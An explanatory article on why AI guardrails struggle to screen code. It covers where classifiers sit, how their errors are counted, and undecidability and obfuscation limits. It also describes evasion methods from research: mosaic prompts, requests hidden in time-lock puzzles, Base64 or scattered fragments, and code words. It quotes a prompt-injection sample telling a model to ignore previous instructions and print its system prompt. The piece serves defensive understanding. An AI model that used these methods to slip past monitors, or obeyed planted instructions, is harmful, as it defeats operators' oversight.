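# Why code is hard for AI guardrails to screen

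## How guardrails inspect a coding assistant's work

A guardrail is an automated check that sits outside a language model (an AI system that writes text and code in reply to a prompt). It inspects the model's inputs, outputs or attempted actions, and can block any of them. Companies use guardrails to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks, to keep private data from leaking, and to protect the model from text planted to mislead it. Guardrails now screen a lot of computer code, because developers use language models to write, repair and run programs. Code is harder to screen than ordinary prose. A program's text does not by itself determine what the program will do, it can contain instructions and data unrelated to the program's apparent purpose, and a criminal can use the same tool that a security team runs against its own network.

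Most guardrails rely on classifiers, AI models that attach a label such as "allowed" or "not allowed" to a piece of text. These classifiers are usually smaller than the model they protect. An input classifier labels the prompt, and an output classifier labels the model's answer.

### A check outside the model

Developers also train the model itself to decline some requests. This refusal training changes the network that writes the answers. A guardrail leaves that network unchanged and adds a second system that runs its own check, so it can stop an answer the model has already begun to write. The two look much alike to users, who don't get the help they requested in either case.

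Two models that Anthropic released in June 2026 illustrate the separation. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. When Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a better classifier. If this classifier blocks a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it as a fallback.

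Refusal training remains in place behind the classifiers. In a later post on Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring as layers of one defense. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LlamaFirewall*, which describes Meta's open-source guardrail system, that layers built for chatbots are not enough for a coding assistant. An assistant edits production code and acts on unvetted web pages and emails, so it can do damage without writing an objectionable sentence.

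### One request, from prompt to command

Suppose a developer at an online shop types: "The monthly report counts some customers twice. Please find the mistake and run the tests." Below the request the developer pastes part of a file named report.py:

```
# Monthly report: count each customer once
customers = []
for order in orders:
    customers.append(order.email)
print(len(customers))
```

The mistake is small. A Python list keeps duplicates, so a customer with two orders is counted twice. Replacing the list with a set, which keeps one copy of each item, fixes the count.

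The sentence and the pasted code reach the model as one prompt, and an input classifier can check them there. Microsoft calls this point "user input" in Foundry, a service that lets companies attach guardrails to models and agents. An agent is a model that can take actions through tools, as a coding assistant does. Foundry has three other points where guardrails can apply: the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. At the input stage, the classifier has the whole request but none of the answer.

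Next the assistant opens the test file, the project's README and perhaps a page of Python documentation. The developer didn't write any of this for the task and may never have read it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, a separate check scans file contents, web pages and command output before they reach the model, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the assistant, the check lets the text through but adds a warning to treat the passage as suspect and return to the user's request.

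A check can also work while the model is computing its answer. An activation classifier takes the model's internal numerical states, called activations, as its input in place of the text. The simplest version is a linear probe, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use to estimate at each point in the text the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

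Here *a* is the list of activations at that point, *w* and *b* are numbers fixed during training, and σ is a function that converts any result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. SC Media reported that Fable 5's safeguards begin with a screen of this sort and pass whatever it flags to a classifier that makes the final decision. LlamaFirewall has a different check for the same stage, which scans the model's written reasoning for signs that its plan has drifted from the user's goal.

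Once the assistant has repaired the code, an output classifier can examine it alone, or an exchange classifier can examine it together with the prompt. The prompt matters because some answers look harmless without it. Cunningham and colleagues moved to exchange classifiers after testers got past a system that checked prompts and answers separately.

Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers language models to companies, by default runs its guardrail once for every 50 characters of streamed output. That is about one line of code, so a function of 5,000 characters triggers 100 checks. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a hypothetical team of 15 developers whose sessions stall under this load. It recommends checking instead when the user's input arrives, when the finished code is ready, and before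 anyone saves the code to a file or commits it to the shared repository. This is mostly meant to reduce cost and delay, but it also means that each check covers more than a line of code.

Last, the assistant has to change report.py and run the tests. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with automated checks, sorts actions by how much harm they could do. It lets the assistant read and search files without a check. It also lets the assistant edit files inside the project, because the developer can review those edits later through version control. A classifier first checks shell commands, web requests and nearly everything else. It therefore checks the command that starts the tests but not the edit to report.py.

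This classifier receives the user's messages and the assistant's actions. Anthropic strips out the model's explanations, so that the model cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the text that tools return, so that instructions planted there never reach it. The classifier is instructed to consider a command's real effect as well as its wording, so if the assistant writes a script and then runs it, the script's contents count. This is hard because, as *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) points out, a coding assistant acts mostly through strings of code or shell text, while developers usually test such classifiers on structured calls. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach, can back up the classifier.

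Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August 14 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, unless the user had already chosen another default.

Each of these checks can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it sits, a limit that *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) describes for controls in general. Sometimes the gap comes from settings. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an agent's guardrail checks user input and final output for violent content, but not tool calls or tool responses. Foundry then doesn't scan those calls and responses for violence, whatever guardrail the underlying model has, because the agent's guardrail overrides the model's. With settings like these, neither the README nor the test command in the shop's session would be checked.

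### Prose about code, code, and mixtures of the two

AWS extended Bedrock's guardrails to code in November 2025. Its documentation page, AWS's *Code domain support*, distinguishes three forms of content:

- **Text with coding intent** is plain language about software. The developer's sentence about the monthly report belongs here.
- **Programming code** is content made up only of code, such as the five lines of report.py.
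- **Hybrid content** mixes the two, as the developer's whole message does.

A coding assistant usually handles a mix of English and code, and the two are hard to separate even inside a program. The first line of report.py is a comment, an English note that Python ignores when it runs the file. Programmers also use English words to name variables and functions, and put sentences in quotation marks for the program to display. AWS lists comments, names and quoted text among what its filters analyze, along with "programming logic and implementation details".

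In the examples AWS gives, though, the filters respond almost entirely to words rather than to the code's logic. One is a request to complete a Python function described as "extract all movies with nudity content", which the filter labels as sexual. The finished function would pick titles out of a list, and a parent could use it to hide them. In another, a program prints "Hello, world!" and a web address, and the filter for personal information detects the address and the name Jeff in a comment. Catching a name in a comment helps keep personal data out of code, but it is a different task from working out what a loop does.

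### Four questions that get confused

When a guardrail flags something in a session like the shop's, it may be checking for a harmful request, a malicious program, a program that is merely insecure, or text that hides an instruction to the model. People often call all of these "unsafe", but the same piece of code can have some of these problems without the others.

Whether a request is harmful depends on what the person wants done, so the same malicious file could appear in both a benign prompt and a prohibited one. Anthropic's published categories for Fable 5 list malware reverse engineering (taking a hostile program apart to learn how it works) as a benign use that its classifiers should allow, but list debugging malware to make it work better as a prohibited use.

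Whether a program is malicious depends on its purpose and whether it is authorized. A US government standard, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, defines malicious code as software "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. The code itself may not show the intent or the authorization. For example, an owner could use a script that empties a folder to clear out old files, and an intruder could use the same script to destroy data.

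An insecure program contains a mistake that an attacker could later use. Suppose the shop's report took a name from a web form and pasted it unaltered into a database query. A visitor who typed the right characters could then change what the query does. Nobody meant any harm, and the remedy is to fix the line rather than refuse the developer. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) reviews a large body of research on how often models write vulnerable code of this kind in reply to neutral prompts, with no attacker involved.

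The question about hidden instructions mainly concerns the model that processes the text, rather than the computer that runs the program. Prompt injection is text inside a file, web page or tool result that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. In an example from AWS's documentation, a user asks whether a short Java program is correct. The program stores and prints one sentence, which tells the reader to ignore previous instructions and print the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). The request is harmless, and the program is not malware and has no significant security flaw. AWS still reasonably calls this a prompt attack, because a model that obeyed the sentence would disclose its operator's instructions.

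One of these problems can lead to another. *Hidden in the Comments* studies hidden instructions, planted in comments, that cause an assistant to write insecure code in response to a harmless request. Each problem has to be looked for in a different place, which is a reason to check for them separately. LlamaFirewall does this with one tool that scans prompts and outside text for injections and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and another, CodeShield, that scans the generated code for insecure patterns. Evaluations do not always separate the problems. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, has a risk class for code that introduces "a concrete security defect or malicious behavior". A single score for that class would not show whether an agent writes careless code or writes malware on request.

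### Counting a guardrail's mistakes

Suppose the shop's guardrail screens 1,000 requests in a month, and someone then goes through all of them by hand to decide which were really harmful. The figures are invented:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless requests | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

**Recall** is the share of harmful items that the check catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Some publications instead report the false negative rate, the share of harmful items that the check misses, here 20%.

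**Precision** is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the check flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.

Three out of four alarms in the table are false, even though the false positive rate is only 5%, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. If 500 of the 1,000 requests had been harmful, a guardrail with the same recall and false positive rate would have flagged 400 harmful requests and 25 harmless ones, and its precision would have been 94%. Precision measured on a test set with many attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in an office where attacks are rare.

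Making a check stricter usually raises both its recall and its false positive rate. Some systems reduce this trade-off by checking in two stages. In auto mode, a quick filter is instructed to err on the side of blocking, and a slower filter then reasons step by step about only the actions the first one flagged. Anthropic found that adding the second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through.

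All three measures also depend on what the reviewer of the 1,000 requests counts as harmful. Suppose the guardrail let through 130 requests that led to insecure code, and the reviewer decides to count those as harmful too. The guardrail's decisions stay the same, but its recall falls from 80% (16 of 20) to 11% (16 of 150).

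## Why a program's text does not settle what it does

The recall and precision figures for the shop's guardrail assumed that someone could go through 1,000 requests by hand and decide which were harmful. When a request contains a program, careful reading may not be enough to decide. Both of these Python programs print "Hello!":

```
print("Hello!")
```

```
codes = [72, 101, 108, 108, 111, 33]
print("".join(chr(c) for c in codes))
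```

A filter that searches for the word "Hello" finds it in the first program but not in the second, which builds the word from the numbers computers use to represent its letters.

A **semantic property** of a program depends only on what the program does when it runs, so two programs that behave alike either both have it or both lack it. Printing "Hello!" is a semantic property, while containing the word "Hello" is a syntactic property, which a filter can check from the code's text alone. A guardrail for code mostly has to check semantic properties, such as whether a script deletes files or sends a password to a stranger.

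Whether a program is malicious also depends on authorization, as with the script that empties a folder. The classic theorems concern only the narrower task of predicting a program's behavior, and even that is impossible to do perfectly.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a program will stop or run forever. It goes back to a 1936 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing.

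The obvious method is to run the program and wait. If it stops, the question is settled. If it is still running after a million steps, though, it might stop at step 1,000,001. Another method is to watch for the machine to return to exactly the same state, since it will then repeat itself endlessly. But a program that keeps counting upward runs forever without repeating a state. As Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, the failure of two methods doesn't prove that every method fails. Turing's argument covers all of them:

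1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker called *halts*. It takes the text of any program, always finishes, and always gives the right answer, "stops" or "runs forever".
2. A program can take any text as input, including its own.
3. A programmer could therefore write a short program called *contrary*, which runs *halts* on the text of *contrary* and then does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "stops", *contrary* loops forever. If the answer is "runs forever", *contrary* stops.
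4. Whichever answer *halts* gives about *contrary* is wrong.

Programmers can easily do what steps 2 and 3 require, so the assumption in step 1 must be false. Any real version of *halts* gives a wrong answer, or never answers, for some programs. Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable.

### A greeting that waits for another program

The same difficulty affects questions that seem to have nothing to do with stopping. This program prints a greeting only if another program eventually stops:

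```
from itertools import count, product

def other_program():
    for limit in count(3):
        for a, b, c, n in product(range(1, limit + 1), repeat=4):
            if n > 2 and a**n + b**n == c**n:
                return

other_program()
print("Hello!")
```

The function tries larger and larger whole numbers until it finds *a*, *b*, *c* and a power *n* above 2 for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The program reaches its last line, which prints the greeting, only if this search succeeds. Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that no such numbers exist, a result known as Fermat's Last Theorem, so the greeting never appears. A patient beginner could follow every line of the program, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to settle whether the last one would ever run.

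The search can be replaced with any other program, P. The combined program runs P with its output switched off, in case P prints a greeting of its own, and then prints "Hello!". It therefore prints "Hello!" exactly when P stops. A perfect greeting checker would determine for every program whether it will ever print "Hello!", so giving it the text of the combined program would reveal whether P stops or runs forever. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect greeting checker exists.

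This kind of argument is a reduction. It shows that solving one problem would also solve another that is known to be unsolvable. Evans uses the same reduction for viruses, replacing the greeting with an instruction to infect a file. To keep P's own file changes from confusing the result, Evans diverts them to temporary copies.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that covers all such questions at once. It has three premises:

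- The property is semantic, so it depends only on a program's behavior.
- The property is non-trivial, which means that some programs have it and others don't.
- The checker must handle every program, always finish, and never be wrong.

Under these conditions, no perfect checker exists. The proof generalizes the greeting example. We can assume that a program that loops forever and produces nothing lacks the property. If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, since a perfect checker for one is a perfect checker for the other. Because the property is non-trivial, some program Q has it. For any program P, we can build a combined program that runs P silently and then runs Q. If P stops, the combined program behaves like Q and has the property. If P never stops, the combined program behaves like the endless loop and lacks the property. A perfect checker for the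 property could therefore determine whether P stops, which would solve the halting problem.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. It defines a guardrail as a machine between the agent and the computer that decides whether a given program may run. A guardrail is "sound" if it blocks every dangerous program and "complete" if it blocks only dangerous ones. In the terms used for the shop, a sound guardrail has a recall of 100% and a complete one has a false positive rate of zero. No guardrail can be both when "dangerous" is a non-trivial semantic property. A finite blacklist can't even be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs. Anyone can make a new one by taking an existing one and adding a line that has no effect.

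### Cohen's impossible virus detector

Fred Cohen, whose work in the 1980s began the formal study of computer viruses, reached a similar conclusion about security software. He defined a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) supposes that a perfect detector exists and imagines a program that runs the detector on itself. The program infects others only if the result is "not a virus". If the result is "virus", the program infects nothing, so either result is wrong and a perfect detector cannot exist.

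The program needs a copy of the detector, and a company that runs its guardrail on its own servers doesn't share copies. This secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to find a program that the guardrail misjudges, but the theorem still rules out a perfect guardrail, whether published or secret.

Cohen also considered viruses that insert random statements into each new copy. A detector might recognize such a copy by proving it equivalent to a known virus, but a similar contradiction shows that no method can do this for every pair of programs. Someone can write a detector for any particular virus, but whatever the detector, someone can write a virus that gets past it. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch many viruses, which is roughly how antivirus companies went on to work.

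### What a practical check can give up

The proofs assume an idealized computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle simulate a program until it either stops or repeats a state. This is impractical even for a very simple computer. Evans considers one with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

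Dropping the requirement that a checker handle every program helps much more. A checker that only had to handle the Fermat program could always answer "no" and be correct. Most code that developers send to an assistant is also far easier to predict than the Fermat program. For example, the loop in the shop's report.py goes through a list of orders and stops at the end of the list.

A time limit makes the question decidable too. A checker can determine whether a program without outside input prints "Hello!" in its first million steps by running it for a million steps. But this doesn't show what the program does afterward, so a malicious program can pass the check by delaying its harmful behavior.

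A check can also err on the safe side. It might approve a program only when it can prove that the program never prints "Hello!", and reject everything else. Rice's theorem allows such a check, which would miss nothing, but guarantees that it will reject some harmless programs. The Fermat program would probably be one of them. Many practical code analyzers make a compromise of this kind. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) also objects to excessive caution because blocking permissible answers may withhold what people need to recognize a danger. This concern applies to code because security staff need to read and write about attacks to stop them.

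The people who run a system can restrict the language. If programs may contain only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, every program stops, so the halting problem no longer arises. This works for a settings file or a short menu of approved commands, but not for a coding assistant, whose users want all of Python. Even in the restricted language, checking can take too long. If a program reads 100 yes-or-no settings, they have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try.

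Evans and Cohen differ on whether watching a program run avoids the problem. Evans argues that a system that observes programs and disrupts bad behavior could in theory be perfect, provided someone can define bad behavior precisely enough. Cohen argues that precise detection by behavior is also undecidable. A compiler (a program that translates source code into a runnable form) meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether that activity is legitimate therefore depends on the compiler's input, which a detector would again have to judge by appearance. Both points can be right, because a monitor can stop a forbidden step when a program attempts it, without predicting anything, but somebody has to decide which steps to forbid.

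Rice's theorem implies that a guardrail that accepts programs in a general-purpose language will let through some programs with the forbidden behavior, block some without it, or fail to give an answer for some. The theorem doesn't give the error rate, which could be one in three or one in a billion on the code that developers actually send. Even if that rate is low, an attacker can search for the programs on which the guardrail fails.

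### How far obfuscation can go

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Companies do this to protect their software from competitors, and malware authors do it to avoid detection. If perfect obfuscation were possible, reading an obfuscated program would reveal no more than running it.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), defined this idea precisely. Its obfuscator turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger and slower, meaning that its size and running time stay within a fixed power of the original's. O(P) must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything someone could efficiently work out from its text, they could also work out by feeding inputs to P and looking at the results.

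Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that its text reveals no more than running it would. They constructed a family of functions, each with a one-bit secret that anyone can extract from any program that computes the function, however scrambled. Someone who can only try inputs can do little better than guess the secret. Having the text helps because it can be used as input to another program.

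The proof shows that some specially built programs can't hide everything. It doesn't show that a filter can read any particular piece of malware, so it isn't good news for guardrails. Malware can get past a filter without being a virtual black box. Barak and colleagues called their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and left open whether weaker forms of obfuscation were possible.

One weaker form is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient method can tell which of them an iO-obfuscated program came from. This guarantee doesn't cover programs that behave differently, so it doesn't directly imply that a filter will confuse a harmful program with a harmless one. But iO is stronger than its definition suggests. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) notes a proof by Goldwasser and Rothblum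 that efficient iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, which roughly means that the obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of similar size that does the same job.

For years cryptographers weren't sure that iO could exist. They based their constructions on new mathematical assumptions, several of which other researchers broke. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build it from four assumptions that researchers had already studied for other purposes. Two concern the difficulty of solving linear equations with random errors, one concerns a type of algebraic group common in cryptography, and one concerns very simple generators of random-looking bits. According to *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026), it is still an open question whether standard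 assumptions also allow a version that resists quantum computers.

Malware protected by iO is unlikely to appear soon. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, write that iO "remains far from practical". They estimate that they have made one step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster than in an earlier method, but the remaining steps still take a lot of computation. For guardrails, iO establishes a limit in principle. If its assumptions hold, a program can have a form in which studying the text helps very little.

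### Disguised worms and static detectors

Simpler methods are enough for attackers. In the mid-2000s, most virus scanners looked for known sequences of bytes, and researchers were starting to build detectors that looked for patterns of behavior in the code. Both used static analysis, which examines a program without running it. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) asked how well the newer detectors would withstand an attacker who knew how they worked.

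Researchers built a tool that replaces simple values in finished programs with calculations that always give the same value but are hard to resolve without running them. An analyzer needs those values to follow what a program does. The researchers tested the tool on three worms (malware that spreads from one computer to another) and four commercial scanners. Every scanner recognized all three worms before they were rewritten. Afterward, two scanners missed all three, and the other two missed one each. An advanced research detector that looked for behavior also recognized all three beforehand and none afterward.

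The disguise rarely broke the programs. Moser and colleagues rewrote the 93 programs in a standard Linux package, and the rewritten programs passed all 210 of the package's checks. When they rewrote 774 applications on another Linux system, 11 crashed. With the simpler calculations, the code grew by an average of 237%, and demanding programs took about 50% longer to run. Few malware authors would mind, since the victim's computer does the extra work.

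A stronger version of the tool ties each hidden value to a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a long list of conditions. It is NP-hard, and computer scientists generally believe that no method can solve every instance of such a problem quickly. An analyzer could therefore take far too long to work out the exact value, even for an ordinary program on an ordinary computer with finite memory.

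This kind of hardness applies to the worst case, though, and solvers handle many 3SAT puzzles easily. An analyzer can also raise an alarm without working out the exact value. Moser and colleagues mention that a scanner could flag programs that look obfuscated, which would catch their own rewritten worms but also honest companies' protected software. They preferred dynamic analysis, which observes a program while it runs, because most disguises stop working once the computer executes the code. The tests used three worms and the scanners of 2007, so they don't measure how today's products would do. They do show that a detector can perform perfectly on known malware and still fail completely when someone tries to evade it.

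### Filtering a model's answers by meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied these arguments to language models in *LLM Censorship*. They call a filter "semantic" if it permits or blocks text by its meaning, as most guardrail classifiers are supposed to do. Since models can write programs, a perfect semantic filter would have to decide what any program does, and Rice's theorem rules this out. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, where text has a maximum length and computers have limited memory, so they offer a second argument that holds for text of limited length.

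The argument begins with transformations that the recipient can reverse, such as encryption. Suppose a guardrail forbids the answer "Hello!", and a user and a model have agreed that "The report is ready" stands for "Hello!". If the greeting is forbidden because of what it conveys, the coded sentence should be forbidden too, at least when the recipient knows the code. But under some code, any permitted sentence can stand for any forbidden one, and the filter has no information about which codes the user knows. If the model can apply any such code on request, a consistent filter must either forbid every answer or permit every answer.

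The logic holds, but the result depends heavily on the definition. A codebook with an entry for a harmful program has to contain that program, so a user who has the codebook learns almost nothing new from the model. Glukhov and colleagues recognize that a real attacker would need a general rule, such as encryption, that works without the attacker knowing the answer in advance. Ordinary encrypted text looks like gibberish, and a cautious guardrail can block what it can't read. They also note that the strict result doesn't apply to a filter that sees the user's input along with the output, as the exchange classifiers adopted by Cunningham and colleagues do. A guardrail that sees only the model's answer still can't rule out that a harmless-looking answer means something else to the person who asked for it.

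### Harmless answers that combine

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a user can get past a guardrail without secret code, by requesting a forbidden program in harmless pieces. Suppose a guardrail forbids programs that greet Ada by name. A user opens three separate conversations and asks for a function that prints any text, a function that joins two words, and a list of common first names. Nothing in these requests would justify blocking them, and the user can quickly combine the results into the forbidden program. They call such requests "mosaic prompts". Their more serious example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Each of its functions can be harmless on its own.

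Code suits this approach particularly well because programmers routinely build programs from small, independent functions. Even judging each function's behavior perfectly would not solve the problem, since each function is harmless on its own.

In the most extreme version, a guardrail permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". A user could still extract a forbidden program by asking the model to write it, convert it to bits and reveal one bit per conversation. At eight bits per character, a 5,000-character program would take 40,000 conversations. That is possible in theory, but a company that monitors its accounts would have a good chance of noticing.

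This argument assumes that the filter examines each conversation separately and that the user knows how the parts fit together. A provider can weaken the first assumption by examining a user's conversations as a group, but Glukhov and colleagues expect such a filter to remain vulnerable, and users can open several accounts. Because of the second assumption, a novice who doesn't know which functions ransomware needs gains little from asking for them separately, unless the model also supplies the plan. An expert gains more, but could probably have written the functions anyway. Checking individual answers therefore still has some value. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring, rather than rely on a better classifier.

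### When the filter is weaker than the model

A guardrail usually has to use less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can be enough to defeat the guardrail. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a predictable amount of computation to solve and can't be solved much faster by using more computers.

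The standard puzzle uses repeated squaring. Start from 2 and square ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Each squaring needs the result before it, but someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and they can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. With a number hundreds of digits long in place of 77 and an enormous number of squarings, the maker of the puzzle, who knows the factors, still finds the answer quickly. Everyone else has to do all the squarings, if the cryptographic assumption is correct.

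Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a request inside an ordinary-looking prompt:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the solution to a puzzle unlocks it. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A language model normally makes random choices among likely next words as it writes. The attacker has a small model write an innocent prompt but uses the bits from step 1 in place of its random choices.
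3. The target model works backward from the prompt's words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the target model has no time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution it can't distinguish this prompt from a truly innocent one.

The resulting text doesn't look like gibberish, so a rule against unreadable input wouldn't block it. The weak point is step 3. The theorem proves that a model with this behavior exists, but Ball and colleagues accept that the behavior is contrived. No ordinary developer would train a model to look for puzzles in its users' word choices. They reply that flaws which once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that control digital money. That is a fair reason for caution, but it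 doesn't show that any current model has this weakness. The theorem matters most to someone filtering a model they didn't build and can't inspect.

Two further theorems drop the requirement that the filter be faster than the model, and they rest on weaker assumptions. In the first, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In the second, the attacker uses the model's public key, and the proof needs public-key encryption. Both theorems require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

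Ball and colleagues prove a result about output filters that is closer to the problem of code. A model can produce answers with harmful consequences that no efficient filter can tell from safe answers, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The result depends on the harm being hard to recognize, since, as they note, building the filter would be trivial if harmful answers were easy to spot.

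A program need not meet that easy condition, though prose often does. Imagine a program that squares a number repeatedly for a week, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number whose factors only the programmer knows. It then prints "Hello!" only if the last remainder ends in 7. A guardrail with one second to decide has no known way to find out whether the greeting will appear, even though the program is short, readable and certain to stop. The guardrail could still block the program for being strange. Rice's theorem leaves open the same cautious choice, and in both cases the guardrail would block harmless programs too.

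These theorems cover filters that sit outside the model and lack full access to its internal workings. The activation classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe read the model's internal states, so the proofs don't directly apply to them. If a model has decoded a hidden request, those states may contain a trace of it that a classifier can find. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from external filters alone, but they don't prove that a check inside the model would succeed.

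## Instructions and data hidden inside code

The time-lock theorem hides a request by building a puzzle into the wording of a prompt. Few people would need anything so elaborate, because an ordinary program has plenty of room for text that does nothing when it runs. Here is the shop's repaired report with two extra lines at the top:

```
# Reminder: water the office plants on Friday
note = "SGVsbG8h"
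customers = {order.email for order in orders}
print(len(customers))
```

Python skips the comment on the first line. It stores the text on the second line but never uses it, so the program would print the same number without either line. A language model that opens the file still receives all four lines, and the first two could affect its answer. Even a perfect analysis of the program's behavior would not help a guardrail here, because those two lines don't affect that behavior.

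Many other parts of a project can contain text. Programmers choose the names of variables and functions, usually without affecting the result. Test files contain invented customers and complaints, because the shop's software has to cope with whatever real customers type. Configuration files mix settings with notes to colleagues. A stray sentence in a large project's test data looks normal, though it would stand out in an essay.

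### A greeting in Base64

The string on the second line is "Hello!" in Base64, an encoding that writes any data with 64 common characters. Programmers use it because email, web pages and settings files are built for text, while images and cryptographic keys can contain any bytes at all. Base64 converts three bytes at a time:

1. The letters H, e and l have the codes 72, 101 and 108. In binary these are 01001000, 01100101 and 01101100.
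2. Regrouping the 24 digits in sixes gives 010010, 000110, 010101 and 101100, or 18, 6, 21 and 44.
3. The Base64 alphabet runs from A to Z, then a to z, then 0 to 9 and two symbols, counting from zero. Number 18 is S, 6 is G, 21 is V and 44 is s.

The other three characters, "lo!", become "bG8h" in the same way. Anyone can reverse the steps without a password.

Such blocks are common in legitimate software. Web developers embed small icons in pages as Base64, and administrators store security certificates in it. Programmers also compress scripts into unreadable lines so that pages load faster. An encoded block is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a guardrail that blocked every one would stop a lot of ordinary work.

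A guardrail can instead look for strings that fit a known encoding, decode them, and give the classifier the result along with the original. For the shop's file, the classifier would receive "Hello!".

Decoding one short string takes little computation, but the guardrail often has to guess which strings are encoded. The word "customer", for example, is valid Base64 and decodes to six bytes of nonsense. Someone can also encode text twice or compress it first, so the guardrail has to decode repeatedly and set a limit on depth and size. Many encoded blocks are images, which a text classifier can't judge. Encrypted data is unreadable without the key, and a list of known encodings won't include one that a user has just invented.

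### When the classifier understands less than the model

A capable language model can often read a short Base64 string without a decoder and follow a request through a large amount of code. The smaller model behind a typical guardrail may miss content that the larger one can interpret.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind placed requests for help with cyberattacks before, after or between whole code repositories. The prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers gave three Gemini models the same instructions for detecting the misuse. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest, missed 55% of the attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%.

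On short attacks without the surrounding code, Flash Lite missed 11% and Flash missed 9%. The short and long tests used different requests, but the long code probably explains most of the difference. Model size wasn't the only factor, since the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13% of the long attacks, more than Flash. The test measured only how well a model finds a plain, unencoded request in a lot of code. Encoding the requests might have widened the gap.

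### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Sometimes a classifier needs text from a different part of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's testers got past an earlier pair of classifiers in two general ways. They scattered pieces of a request through ordinary code, so that the input classifier received only harmless-looking fragments. They also had the model answer in code words, which the output classifier couldn't interpret without the prompt. By contrast, a classifier that can decode Base64 doesn't need the prompt to read an answer encoded that way.

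An exchange classifier has the prompt to help it interpret the code words. It can also catch scattered requests, because the model often has to put the pieces together in its answer. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
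|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
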